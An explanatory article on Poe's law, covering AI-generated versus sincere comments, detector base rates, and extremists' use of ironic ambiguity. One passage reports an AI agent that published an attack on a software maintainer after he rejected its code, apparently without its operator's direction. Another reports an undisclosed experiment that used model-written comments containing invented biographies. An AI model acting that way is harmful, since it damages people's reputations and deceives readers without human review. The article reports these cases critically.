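# Poe's law and the difficulty of telling satirical or AI-generated online comments from sincere ones

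## What a reader has to judge about an online comment

Poe's law is an internet adage from 2005. It holds that, without a clear sign of humour, someone will take a parody of an extreme view for a sincere statement of it, a parody being an imitation that mocks its target. Since about 2019 readers of forums and social media have faced a further difficulty, because programs known as language models can write comments that pass for a person's. Both difficulties can attach to a single comment. Suppose this fictional one appears under a local newspaper's story about library funding, from an account that has never posted before:

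> Public libraries are legalised theft. Close every one of them and send the borrowers a bill for everything they have read since childhood.

A writer who thinks free lending robs authors could post an angry comment about libraries in earnest. A library supporter could post the same words to mock people who think so, and a language model could produce them in a second or two on request.

### Sincerity and provenance

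A reader who wonders whether a comment is "real" may be asking about its sincerity or its provenance. A comment is sincere if the person responsible for it believes what it says. Its provenance is where the text came from, which may be a person, a language model or both. Knowing one does not settle the other, because a person can write satire without a language model or use one to express a sincere view.

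| | The person responsible believes it | The person responsible does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | An opponent of public libraries types out a real opinion | A library supporter parodies such opponents |
| **A language model wrote it** | An opponent of public libraries asks a chatbot for a comment, agrees with the result and posts it | Someone with no view on libraries has a model write the comment to start a quarrel |

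People who post model-written text that they agree with are probably common, though easy to overlook. On LinkedIn, a networking site where professionals post under their own names, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) used detection software to follow authors as they took up AI. Their AI-assisted posts were longer than other posts and asked more openly for comments, shares and follows. The study measured wording and engagement, not belief, but it seems safe to assume that most of these authors stand by what they post. By contrast, researchers running an undisclosed experiment on a Reddit debating forum used model-written comments that were not sincere. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the comments included biographical details of half a dozen people who never existed.

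Actual writing does not always fit the table's categories. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes one writer who asks an AI system only to correct the grammar, another who accepts its outline but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and reconstructs every paragraph. For the article itself, a model proposed structures and generated portions of early drafts, while Schnell rewrote most sections and takes sole responsibility for the result. The label "AI-generated comment" fits best where a model produced most of the wording, regardless of who posted it. Sincerity is also a matter of degree, since people post things that they half believe.

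The origin of a comment matters even when the words are identical. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right way to interpret a text, and to treat whoever published it, depends on the process that produced it. It also argues that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it. A simpler reason is that readers use comments to gauge how many people hold a view. A library board can learn something about local opinion from fifty hostile comments by fifty residents, but if one resident produced them all with a chatbot, the board learns only what that resident thinks, even if the resident is sincere.

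Readers also judge sincerity by whether they think a person or an AI wrote the text. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States, in experiments that Molnar described in The Conversation. Participants who knew AI had written a message called its sender "lazy" and "insincere". Those told nothing about authorship judged the sender as favourably as those who believed a person had written the same text, and frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Inferring insincerity from AI use has some basis, because a thoughtful message normally takes time and mental energy, and that effort signals the sender's investment in the relationship, according to a University of Michigan summary of the work.

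How much a writer uses AI seems to matter too. In a survey of 1,100 US professionals reported by HR Dive, more than 80% considered supervisors sincere if they used AI lightly, compared with 40% to 52% if they relied on it heavily. However, this evidence comes from apologies and workplace messages. Readers may expect less effort from a stranger commenting online about libraries, and so penalise AI use less.

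### Whether a model can mean what it writes

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing by adjusting its internal numbers, of which current systems have billions, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. With this training alone, a model only continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and answers questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. An instruction can specify the opinion and tone as well as the subject, so one model can write both an attack on public libraries and a defence of them within a minute.

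A model's comments may be neither sincere nor insincere. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) examines whether chatbots can assert anything, that is, put a statement forward as true. Liars assert things they don't believe, so assertion can't require believing what one says, but it plausibly requires the capacity to believe or disbelieve it. The paper quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". If a model has no beliefs, its comment attacking libraries can be neither honest nor dishonest on the model's part.

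Philosophers disagree about whether AI models can assert anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity can assert only if those it deals with can sanction it. A person caught lying loses credibility, which is bad for that person. Butlin and Viebahn argue that current models have no interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They compare such models to a thermometer that has a feedback button and recalibrates after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature.

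Williams and Bayne prefer a middle category, "proto-assertion", which they illustrate with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. They argue that chatbots, like the toddler, partly meet the requirements for assertion, and they cite experiments in which researchers made a model treat false statements as true by altering its internal activity. Those experiments are evidence of something like belief, but they fall well short of showing that a model holds a view about libraries, much less one it would keep if given the opposite instruction.

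Online comments can usually be judged without settling this dispute, because somebody chose to post the text. The philosopher Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she speaks is her father's. Butlin and Viebahn similarly allow that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions" on their own behalf. Williams and Bayne object that nobody in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot plays the father's role. Their objection is much weaker against a comment that a person requested, read and posted. Such a comment is sincere if that person believes it. The opponent of libraries who posts a chatbot's paragraph because they agree with it is therefore sincere, unlike someone who posts it to start a quarrel.

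This works less well when the operator, the person who sets up and runs a model's account, never reads the text. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that lets a model act by itself, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The Decoder reported that the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February. In a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication, and described typical instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

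If the most likely of these accounts is right, nobody believed or disbelieved the accusations when they appeared, so they were neither sincere nor insincere. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the proxy view cannot settle who is responsible for what chatbots say, and cases like this one lend the argument some support. Still, responsibility for harm does not depend on belief, so a reader can blame the operator for carelessness, and for keeping the agent running for six days after the attack, without deciding what the operator thought of Shambaugh.

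### What writing leaves out

If someone had made the library comment at a dinner table, few guests would have had trouble telling whether it was sincere. They would have heard the speaker's tone and seen their face, and they might have known that the speaker volunteers at the library on Saturdays. Someone reading a written comment from a new account has none of this information.

Voice appears to matter most in judging both whether a comment is sincere and whether a person wrote it. *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016) tested how a humanlike voice affects the chance of mistaking a person for a machine or a machine for a person. People were more likely to infer a human author when they heard words spoken than when they read them. In later experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science summarised in *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind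 It*, political opponents seemed more human when heard than when read, and adding video to the audio made no difference. The results were less consistent when speaker and listener agreed, so the loss of voice may do the most harm in disagreements, where extreme comments appear.

According to the same association's *You're Joking*, three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger found that people are also bad at judging the emotional tone of emails, whether the writer is a friend or a stranger. Knowing the writer therefore helps less than one might hope, at least when the reader has only the text.

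Unlike a reader of a finished essay, a reader of comments can reply with a question. Schnell recalls Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words only repeat themselves when questioned, and contrasts it with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human by asking questions, choosing each one in light of the last answer. A comment thread lies between the two. A reader can ask the library's critic which authors have lost money, and a parodist's answer may reveal the parody. But the critic may never answer, and an operator can have a model write the reply too.

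### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

Some readers and moderators use detectors, software that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Schnell distinguishes a text's statistical resemblance to machine writing from the conclusion that a machine wrote it, and both from a claim about what a particular person did, and each step needs further evidence. Whether the person meant the comment is a separate question that a detector does not address.

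A detector can flag human-written text as AI-generated (a false positive) or miss text that is AI-generated (a false negative). How much trust a flag deserves depends on how often the detector makes these errors and on the base rate, which is the share of all comments in the forum that are AI-generated.

On a forum with 10,000 comments, a detector might catch 90% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flag 1% of the human ones. If 5% of the comments are AI-generated, it flags 450 of the 500 AI-generated comments and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 83% of its flags are right. If 1% are AI-generated, it flags 90 AI-generated comments and 99 human ones, so about 48% of its flags are right.

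| Base rate | AI-generated comments | Correct flags | Missed | Human comments wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |

The share of a detector's flags that are correct is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate (the share of comments that are AI-generated), s is the share of AI-generated comments that the detector catches, and f is the share of human comments that it wrongly flags. Schnell considers a weaker detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-generated, and 95% are correct when half of them are.

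A reader's guess about whether a comment is parody depends on a base rate in much the same way. The comment about legalised theft is probably a joke on a forum for library campaigners, where real opponents seldom post, but probably not on a forum for people who want libraries closed.

The 1% false-positive rate in the example is realistic for a good detector. Researchers often test at that rate, as *AEyeDE* (2026) does, because they consider false accusations unacceptable in academic and forensic use. The rate can be far higher outside the conditions a detector was built for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on Kazakh text, and one of them, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of human-written passages. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 2,400 of a forum's 9,500 human comments.

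Researchers can measure a detector's false positives by running it on text that is almost certainly human. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from before 2022 and counted every flag as an error. Two detectors both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring two such detectors to agree should remove most false positives, but it would also miss some more AI text.

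False negatives in actual use are harder to count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives no estimate of them because nobody knows which applicants really used AI. A forum moderator has the same problem, and usually does not know the base rate either. The share of comments that a detector flags is a poor estimate of the base rate. In the example, the detector flags 545 of the 10,000 comments when 500 are AI-generated, which is close, but it flags 189 when only 100 are and 100 when none are.

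## 1982 to 2012: smileys, Nathan Poe's post and what the law claims

Computer users began marking their jokes more than twenty years before Nathan Poe wrote the post behind Poe's law, because other users kept taking the jokes seriously. An unusually well-preserved example comes from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where computer scientists shared an electronic bulletin board in the early 1980s.

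### The mercury joke and the smiley

On 16 September 1982, according to the transcript published as *"Joke" Conversation Thread in which the :-) Was Invented*, Neil Swartz posted a physics puzzle about a lit candle and a drop of mercury in a lift whose cable has snapped. Five hours later Howard Gayle posted a notice headed "WARNING!", reporting that a physics experiment had contaminated the leftmost lift with mercury and caused slight fire damage, and that decontamination should be complete by 08:00 on Friday. The joke was clear to anyone who had followed the puzzle, but to others the notice looked plausible, and a mercury spill had closed parts of another university building the year before. People were upset, and that evening Rudy Nedved explained the joke and apologised for spoiling it.

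The next morning Swartz suggested marking jokes with a star in the subject line. Colleagues proposed a percent sign, an ampersand and the sequence {#}, which its inventor thought looked like two lips with teeth showing. About two hours after Swartz's suggestion, Scott Fahlman put a star on a message about 40,000 decomposing pigeons in the centre lift and added that, despite the star, the message was not a joke, which showed that anyone could misuse the marker. Jim Crowley thought jokes needed no marker, provided they did not look like real warnings "to all but a few".

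On 19 September Fahlman proposed :-) as the joke marker and told people to read it sideways. He added that it would probably be more economical to mark the things that were not jokes, and suggested :-( for that. Within three days colleagues were putting smileys in their subject lines. In a Carnegie Mellon University article for the smiley's 25th anniversary, Fahlman recalled that when someone made a sarcastic remark on the board, a few readers would miss the joke and each would post "a lengthy diatribe in response". Nobody could find the original proposal until September 2002, when Jeff Baird of the university's facilities staff recovered it from a backup tape, according to Mike Jones.

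By the end of 1983 the smiley had reached Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that then connected hundreds of machines and thousands of people. *Emily Post for Usenet* (Schwarz, 1983) gave newcomers rules of etiquette, the eighth of which was to avoid sarcasm and facetious remarks. Schwarz explained that readers had no tone of voice or body language to go on, so anyone who posted satire without a smiley, "no matter how obvious the satire is to you", should expect people to take it seriously. People now cite Poe's law mostly to make the same point, but Schwarz's rule covers satire on any subject and implies nothing about the people being mocked.

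### What Poe wrote

On 10 August 2005 a creationist, who believed in divine creation rather than evolution, opened a thread on christianforums.com about supposed contradictions in evolutionary theory. By October 2011 it had 176 replies and more than 41,000 views, according to Know Your Meme, a site that records the history of internet jokes and sayings. One participant told another, "Good thing you included the winky. Otherwise people might think you are serious." Nathan Poe, whom Dictionary.com's entry *Poe's Law* describes as an agnostic member of the forum, replied with what he called "Poe's law". He wrote that it is "utterly impossible to parody a Creationist" without "someone" mistaking the parody for the real thing, unless the author adds a winking smiley or an equally obvious sign of a joke.

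So the law began as a comment on a joke that did carry a marker. Its wording is also narrower than many later summaries. Poe mentioned only creationists, and he wrote that "someone" will be fooled, which can be true even if nearly everyone gets the joke.

If each reader has the same chance q of mistaking a parody for a sincere statement, and readers judge independently, the chance that at least one of n readers will be fooled is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With a 1% chance of error and 300 readers, it is about 95%. A parody that 99 in 100 readers understand will therefore probably fool someone in a busy thread, although readers there are not really independent, since the first to spot the joke may warn the rest. Taken literally, "utterly impossible" is still too strong, because a parody with only a few readers may fool none of them.

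Poe added a specific target, creationists, to Schwarz's advice. If creationists in particular cannot be safely parodied, the likely reason is that real creationists already make statements as strange as anything a parodist could invent. The law is therefore both a remark about writing and an insult, and people who cite it may intend either or both.

The adage soon spread beyond creationism. By July 2006, an entry in the user-written Urban Dictionary applied it to fundamentalists in religion and politics, although it kept Poe's "someone". Extremists later used the same doubt about sincerity as cover, and other writers restated the law for AI-generated text. Know Your Meme records two offshoots. "Poe's corollary", from 2008, is the reverse claim that any sincere act of fundamentalism will strike someone as a parody. "Poe's paradox", from 2009, concerns groups such as the editors of Conservapedia,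 a conservative online encyclopedia. According to a critic of the site, newcomers risked expulsion if they were less conservative than the editors, but also if they were equally conservative, because they might then be suspected of parody.

### Aikin's three versions

Scott Aikin, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, analysed the law more carefully than anyone else in this period. He circulated a first version of his paper in January 2009 as *Poe's Law, Group Polarization, and the Epistemology of Online Religious Discourse* and published a longer one, *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, in 2012. Both summarise the law as the claim that parodies are "indistinguishable" from sincere statements, which is much stronger than what Poe wrote. But the 2012 paper then distinguishes three versions of the law, which Aikin labels PL1, PL2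 and PL3. He states them for religious extremism and later extends the discussion to politics.

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poe's post | Every unmarked parody of a creationist fools at least one reader | An unmarked parody that fools nobody |
| PL1 | Readers consistently mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincere statements | Evidence that readers rarely make this mistake |
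| PL2 | For every parody page, at least one sincere page is equally extreme | A parody more extreme than any sincere page |
| PL3 | If a parody page has no overt cues, nothing in its content can distinguish it from a sincere one | Readers who can tell such pages apart by content alone |

Aikin aims to clarify what people express when they invoke the law and what follows once they believe it. He states that he is not trying to show that any of these versions of the law is true, and his examples illustrate what each version means rather than test it.

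Aikin's main example for PL1 is Landover Baptist, a website that parodies American fundamentalists with headlines such as "New Evidence Suggests Noah's Sons Rode Flying Dinosaurs". Most of the letters on its mail page scold the site's writers for misreading the Bible or misunderstanding Christianity, and very few confront them about the parody. Aikin points out that the owners probably choose letters from people who missed the joke, because printing the others would spoil it. The mail page therefore proves that some readers were fooled, but it can't be used to estimate what share. The parody was not well hidden, since the site linked to a shop selling atheist T-shirts.

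Professional commentators have made the same mistake. Aikin recounts that in 2007 a commentator on the Fox News programme *Fox and Friends* repeated a spoof story about a "ham task force" at a school district in Maine and insisted he was "not making this up!". In 2011 the liberal television host Rachel Maddow relied on a parody site named ChristWire when she reported that Christians were calling for an invasion of Egypt. Aikin still regards PL1 as weak. On this reading the law may be only a truism about indirect speech, because people also misread sarcasm and irony.

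To support PL2, Aikin pairs parodies with sincere statements. Landover's fictional preacher, Pastor Deacon Fred, sees no point in worrying about global warming when God will soon turn the planet into a fireball. The Republican congressman John Shimkus sincerely cited Genesis to deny that global warming was a danger. Fred also looks forward to watching people burn in hell, and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas taught that the blessed will rejoice in the sufferings of the wicked. A handful of striking matches cannot establish a claim about every parody, and Aikin himself calls his sampling "unsystematic". The match on global warming is also loose, because Fred welcomes the planet's destruction, whereas Shimkus trusted God to prevent it until the appointed time.

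Aikin presents PL3 as a consequence of PL2, arguing that if some sincere pages are just as extreme as parodies, a page's extremity gives a reader no more reason to think it a parody than to think it sincere. This step seems doubtful because it ignores the base rate, the share of such pages that are parodies. Suppose nine library supporters and one real opponent all post the comment about legalised theft. Each parody matches a sincere comment, as PL2 requires, but a reader who knows the proportions and always guesses "parody" will be right nine times in ten. PL2 could therefore be true while readers still had good grounds for a guess. PL3 also concerns only what a page contains, so it does not rule out using the author's other posts or asking the author a question.

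Readers disagreed about whether a report of a creation science fair was sincere. In 2001 a website named Objective Ministries announced the winning entries, which included "My uncle is a man named Steve. (Not a monkey)" and "Using prayer to microevolve latent antibiotic resistance in bacteria". When the Museum of Hoaxes, a website about deceptions, opened a discussion of the page, many participants concluded that it was a hoax. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Poe's Law* describes how its author, who writes about strange beliefs for sceptical readers, believed the page after his own editor sent him the link. His hostility to creationism did not protect him, and may have made the page easier to believe.

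Aikin observes that when someone exposes a hoax in such discussions, others often reply that this one may be fake but link to a real example. Creationists do hold science fairs, and people often cited the page of one from 2004. Exposing a parody ought to remove one piece of evidence against the other side, but after such a reply nobody's opinion changes.

### Parody without a settled target

Aikin and his frequent co-author Robert Talisse also discussed the law in a blog post. *Poe's Law Nevermore?* (2011), a reply on another philosophy blog, gives a different reason why parody might fail. In the early 1950s Spike Jones, a bandleader known for musical parody, declared that nobody could parody rock and roll, though "Weird Al" Yankovic later made a career of doing so. The post suggests that Jones may have been right at the time because the music was too new. A parodist reduces a subject to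 an icon, a simplified figure that the audience recognises, and can't do this until the subject has settled habits. The impressionist Rich Little similarly complained that the television host Johnny Carson had so many mannerisms that no single one represented him.

This changes Poe's insult to creationists. They would be hard to parody because they have not yet settled on a way of arguing, much as a young science, in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's account, has no agreed framework. The post says the same of Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals and attaches its message to whatever tragedy is in the news.

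If PL2 explains why parody fails, parody will keep failing for as long as the target's real supporters keep up with the parodists, whereas if the blog is right, parody should get easier as a movement ages and its phrases become familiar. Landover Baptist fits the blog's account poorly, since atheist readers immediately recognised its preacher as a type. But Landover mocks American fundamentalism as a whole, which may have had a settled form even if creationist argument did not.

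### "Calling Poe"

Aikin is more concerned with how people use the law than with whether it is true. "Calling Poe" means telling someone in a discussion that their comment is so extreme it must be a parody. In one of his examples, a user of a guitarists' forum posts a long and badly constructed defence of creationism. After other users attack it, one "calls Poe's Law" on the author, arguing that nobody could be that stupid without trying.

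The accusation allows only that the creationist is incompetent or insincere, and it contains no argument to answer. Replying "I mean it" establishes sincerity but concedes incompetence. According to Aikin, discussions usually end there or turn into personal attacks. He adds that the accusation is partly a performance for onlookers, often with laughter, and that they learn from it to regard everyone with such views as a fool or a fake.

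Sometimes the suspicion is correct. Aikin notes that many people on a forum run by Richard Dawkins, a biologist and prominent atheist, pretended to be creationists to get attention. A blog popular with atheists banned commenters for what it called "Poe-Trolling". So a reader isn't unreasonable to suspect parody, but asking about the person's reasons would test the suspicion better than announcing it.

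The law also affects how people think about caricature. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack than the real one. Aikin argues that if PL2 holds, nobody can make a straw man of religious extremists, because for every caricature, some real person is just as foolish. Someone who believes that the other side cannot be caricatured has no reason to take its case seriously.

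This is a plausible description of how people reason, but it fails as logic because a straw man misrepresents the particular person or group under discussion. If a councillor proposes shorter library opening hours, it is not fair to say they want to bill users for their childhood reading just because somebody, somewhere, does. Aikin later makes a similar point when he describes people who generalise from a small and egregious sample.

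That generalisation is central to Aikin's argument about group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to adopt more extreme views when they talk mainly to one another. He takes the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who explains it by a shrinking "argument pool": as a group stops listening to outsiders, its members hear fewer objections and state their views more freely. Aikin says the process begins with one vivid case of extremism. People who have seen it start to notice others, just as someone who has learned a new word seems to meet it everywhere, but they overlook moderate opponents. When they do notice a moderate, they may treat any concession as a trick by a closet extremist. The opponents realise that nobody takes them seriously and retreat to their own forums. Meanwhile the group repeats the other side's worst arguments as jokes, so its members can believe they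 have heard both sides.

Aikin argues that the same can happen to atheists. The makers of *Expelled*, a film promoting intelligent design, advertised it with a video in which cartoon versions of famous atheists rap about how much cleverer scientists are than everyone else. Some atheist commenters mistook the video for sincere support and praised it. A Christian blogger then cited their mistake as proof that atheists could not recognise a parody of themselves.

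Aikin's argument is weak because it lacks measurements. He offers a mechanism and some well-chosen anecdotes, but he does not count how often people invoke Poe's law or compare the views of people who have seen it invoked with those of people who have not. Sunstein's work supports the general claim that isolated groups become more extreme, but the further claim that invoking Poe's law contributes to the isolation rests on Aikin's reasoning alone.

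### Four responses and three rules

Aikin then considers four responses to this, which he names after philosophers. The first comes from Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that modern moral debate consists of fragments of rival traditions with no common standard. On this view, mutual contempt is to be expected, and the sensible course is to leave opponents alone and live well within one's own tradition. Aikin objects that withdrawal leaves public life to the other side, that oppressed groups often cannot withdraw, and that polarization begins when people talk only to their own side. He also doubts that the traditions are so far apart, since they agree that theft and murder are wrong.

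A follower of Richard Rorty would welcome the parodies. In this view, arguments rarely change people's minds and ridicule may work when they fail, so some uncertainty about who is serious is acceptable. Aikin answers that irony suits people who feel secure, and that it weakens the commitments of whoever uses it. He doubts that anyone could run a justice system or bring up a child ironically.

Chantal Mouffe argues that political conflict is permanent and that democracy should give it an acceptable form, a position known as agonism. On this view, posing as an opponent counts as a kind of guerrilla action. Aikin grants that agonism allows for honest frustration, but asks why, if politics is conflict at every level, anyone should listen to opponents instead of silencing them. Mouffe answers that opponents have a right to make their case. Aikin thinks this answer already relies on rules of dialogue,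 which the last of the four positions explains better.

That position comes from Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communication that aims at understanding from speech that merely seeks an effect. A parody that passes as sincere is of the second kind. But anyone who complains about it is appealing to a norm of honest communication, so the norm survives its violation. Aikin sides with this view and derives three rules from it:

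1. Learn what the other side thinks from its most intelligent and authoritative representatives.
2. Ask honestly whether the parodies of your own views are accurate.
3. Where even the opponents' best arguments seem to fail, try to construct a better case for them yourself.

These rules reduce the harm of misjudging whether a comment is a parody, but they don't help a reader judge correctly. Someone who has learned the case against public libraries from its best advocates will not think much better or worse of it because of one anonymous comment, regardless of who wrote it or why.

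### What two experiments support

Psychologists had evidence on part of the problem within months of Poe's post. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) tested whether writers can tell how well their tone comes across in e-mail. In five experiments, people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate. In the last two, the researchers traced this overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A writer who intends a sentence as sarcasm "hears" it that way and finds it hard to imagine the sentence without that tone.

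These experiments support Schwarz's warning about satire that seems obvious to its author. They help to explain why parodists leave out the smiley, and they support the general point about indirect speech on which PL1 depends. They have no bearing on PL2, because Kruger and colleagues did not compare parodies with sincere extremist comments. They also do not establish PL3, because writers can overestimate how clear they are even when a careful reader could work out the tone from their words.

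In a second study, *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed a three-minute clip from the comedy programme *The Colbert Report* to 332 students on communication courses at a large university in the American Midwest. Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit of the same name on the programme and rarely broke character. In the clip, he interviews the liberal radio host Amy Goodman, introduces her as a "super liberal lefty" and claims that conservatives are right and liberals wrong. The students rated statements about Colbert from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

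The more conservative students were, the more they tended to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals, while more liberal students tended to think he was not serious. Political views made no significant difference to how funny they found him. Both sides therefore knew they were watching comedy, but disagreed about its target. Misjudging the target is a subtler mistake than that of Landover's angry correspondents, who did not realise there was a joke.

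Politics explained only a modest part of the disagreement. After the researchers allowed for sex, race, age, income, party and previous viewing, it accounted for a further 6.3% of the variation in whether students thought Colbert meant what he said. Moving from one end of the political scale to the other raised the predicted rating for "Stephen Colbert is socially conservative" by about 0.7 points out of 5. The result for whether he was a Republican is harder to assess, because the paper's text gives a coefficient of 0.089, just short of statistical significance, while its table gives 0.113. Men were less likely than women to think that Colbert meant it, and the difference was about as large as that between students four steps apart on the political scale, but the researchers make little of it.

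Every student saw the same clip, although LaMarre and colleagues call the study an experiment. The results therefore indicate which students misread Colbert, but not how much a clearer signal of parody would have helped. Colbert and his character also share a name, so a student who agreed that "Stephen Colbert" meant what he said might have been thinking of the character, who did. The students' average age was 21 and most called themselves independents, so the researchers recommended repeating the study with other adults.

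Even with these reservations, the study is better evidence for PL1 than Landover's mail page, because the researchers did not pick out people who had been fooled. On average, the students rated the statement that Colbert pretended to joke but really meant it at 3.06, almost exactly neutral, although about 95% of them watched the programme at least sometimes. The views in the clip were not especially extreme, and the students could see Colbert's face and hear his voice, so this kind of confusion evidently does not require extreme views or plain text. LaMarre and colleagues describe an older study of *All in the Family*, a 1970s comedy series about a bigot named Archie Bunker, that found something similar. The producer expected viewers to see through Bunker's logic, but those who shared Bunker's politics thought he had a point.

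The Colbert results also count against the Rortian hope that satire can coax people out of their opinions. Aikin cites the study in describing that position, and says that conservatives suspect Colbert is mocking them but still agree with him. The researchers actually found that conservatives tended to think he was on their side. Students who believed that he favoured embedding reporters with American troops in Iraq, a practice he defends in the clip, were also more likely to favour it themselves. The researchers suggest that what students thought Colbert believed influenced their own opinion. But they measured both at about the same time, and students may have attributed their own opinion to a comedian they took for an ally.

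Neither study tested PL2, and testing PL3 would need a different design, in which readers sort parodies from equally extreme sincere statements with every label removed. One result from the Colbert study suggests that familiarity with the source helps readers when the content is ambiguous. The more often students had watched the programme before, the less likely they were to think that Colbert meant what he said.

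## 2013 to 2018: ambiguity used on purpose, and software trained to find sarcasm

Nathan Poe warned parodists that someone would take them seriously. By 2017 some extremists were exploiting the same confusion by posting views they actually held and, if anyone objected, saying they had been joking. Emma Grey Ellis described the practice that June in a *Wired* article that called Poe's law the most important internet phenomenon of the year. Ellis argued that people were hiding behind the law to express beliefs that would otherwise have been unacceptable.

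### Posting a view and calling it a joke

Someone who really wants libraries closed could have written the comment about legalised theft. If readers agree, the writer can stand by it. If readers are outraged, the writer can call it a parody of people who hate libraries and laugh at the readers for missing the joke. Nobody can disprove this from the comment alone. The excuse is believable only because library supporters do write such parodies, and many of them leave out any sign that they are joking.

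NPR's *How Extremists Weaponize Irony To Spread Hate* describes a later example from the livestreamed show of Nick Fuentes, a far-right broadcaster. A viewer asked how to "punish" his wife. Fuentes recommended hitting her, went on like this for minutes, and then told the camera, "Just joking!"

The best evidence that anyone planned such ambiguity is a style guide for writers at the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. According to HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*, which draws on the full 17-page leaked document, the site's system administrator shared it in a chat channel to recruit writers. Salon (2017) quotes the guide's advice to keep the tone light, since most people are uncomfortable with unironic hatred. The guide's next sentence is, "The unindoctrinated should not be able to tell if we are joking or not." Anglin then told his writers that this was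 a ploy and that he really did want to kill Jews.

Anglin meant the ambiguity to win over newcomers as well as to give him an excuse after complaints. He expected them to arrive out of curiosity or for the "naughty humor" and to start agreeing after reading the same points many times. Ambiguity lets such readers laugh before deciding whether they agree. Anglin compared the humour to the cherry flavour in children's medicine.

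HuffPost concludes that when people like this seem to be joking, they "always, always" mean it. The guide justifies that conclusion about the Daily Stormer, but is weak evidence about everyone who posts outrageous jokes. The OK gesture's history involves a much more mixed group of people.

### The OK gesture

In February 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan proposed "Operation O-KKK", in which users would flood social media with the claim that the OK sign, a ring made with the thumb and forefinger, was a white supremacist symbol. A diagram showed how the hand could be read as the letters "WP", for "white power". The Anti-Defamation League's *How the “OK” Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017) recounts how 4chan users created fake accounts and sent the claim to journalists and civil rights organisations, hoping that liberals would embarrass themselves by condemning a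 harmless gesture. The campaign faded after a few days but revived in late April and spread widely.

People on the far right then began posing with the sign to annoy their opponents. In a September 2018 update, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation that tracks hate groups, reported that some of them were well-known white supremacists. Most people who posed with the sign still seemed to want a reaction, and some supporters of Donald Trump had apparently copied it without knowing where it came from.

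The hoax may have built on earlier uses of the sign. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which also monitors extremists, says that the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos had adopted the sign on social media by 2015. It describes the 4chan operation as a response to an argument over whether two right-wing writers had made a "white power sign" in the White House briefing room.

By 2019, according to the ADL's *Okay Hand Gesture*, at least some white supremacists had begun to use the sign sincerely rather than ironically. Its example is Brenton Tarrant, who made the gesture in court in March 2019 after his arrest for the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. The BBC's *Christchurch shootings* suggested that "a trollish gesture" might be a more accurate description. There was little doubt by then that Tarrant was an extremist, so even knowing what a person believes may not be enough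 to tell what they meant by a particular act.

The ADL added the sign and 35 other entries to its database of hate symbols that September. "Context is always key," one of its directors said in MPR News' *The 'OK' hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate* (2019). Almost everyone who makes the sign still means that something is fine, and the ADL says that many people have faced false accusations of racism since 2017. Because racist uses are so rare, someone who treats every OK sign as suspicious will mostly accuse innocent people. When viewers accused a lawyer of flashing the sign at a Senate hearing in 2018, the fact-checking site Snopes (2018) noted that it could not read minds and could not establish what she had intended.

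### Judging the result instead of the intention

One response is to stop asking what the author meant. Phillips and Milner (2017), in *The Ambivalent Internet*, study jokes, memes and harassment that they call "ambivalent", in the older sense of "both, on both sides". One of their examples is a three-wolf T-shirt that attracted hundreds of joke reviews on Amazon. Some reviewers may have wanted to mock poor white Americans and others to celebrate them, but the reviews look much the same.

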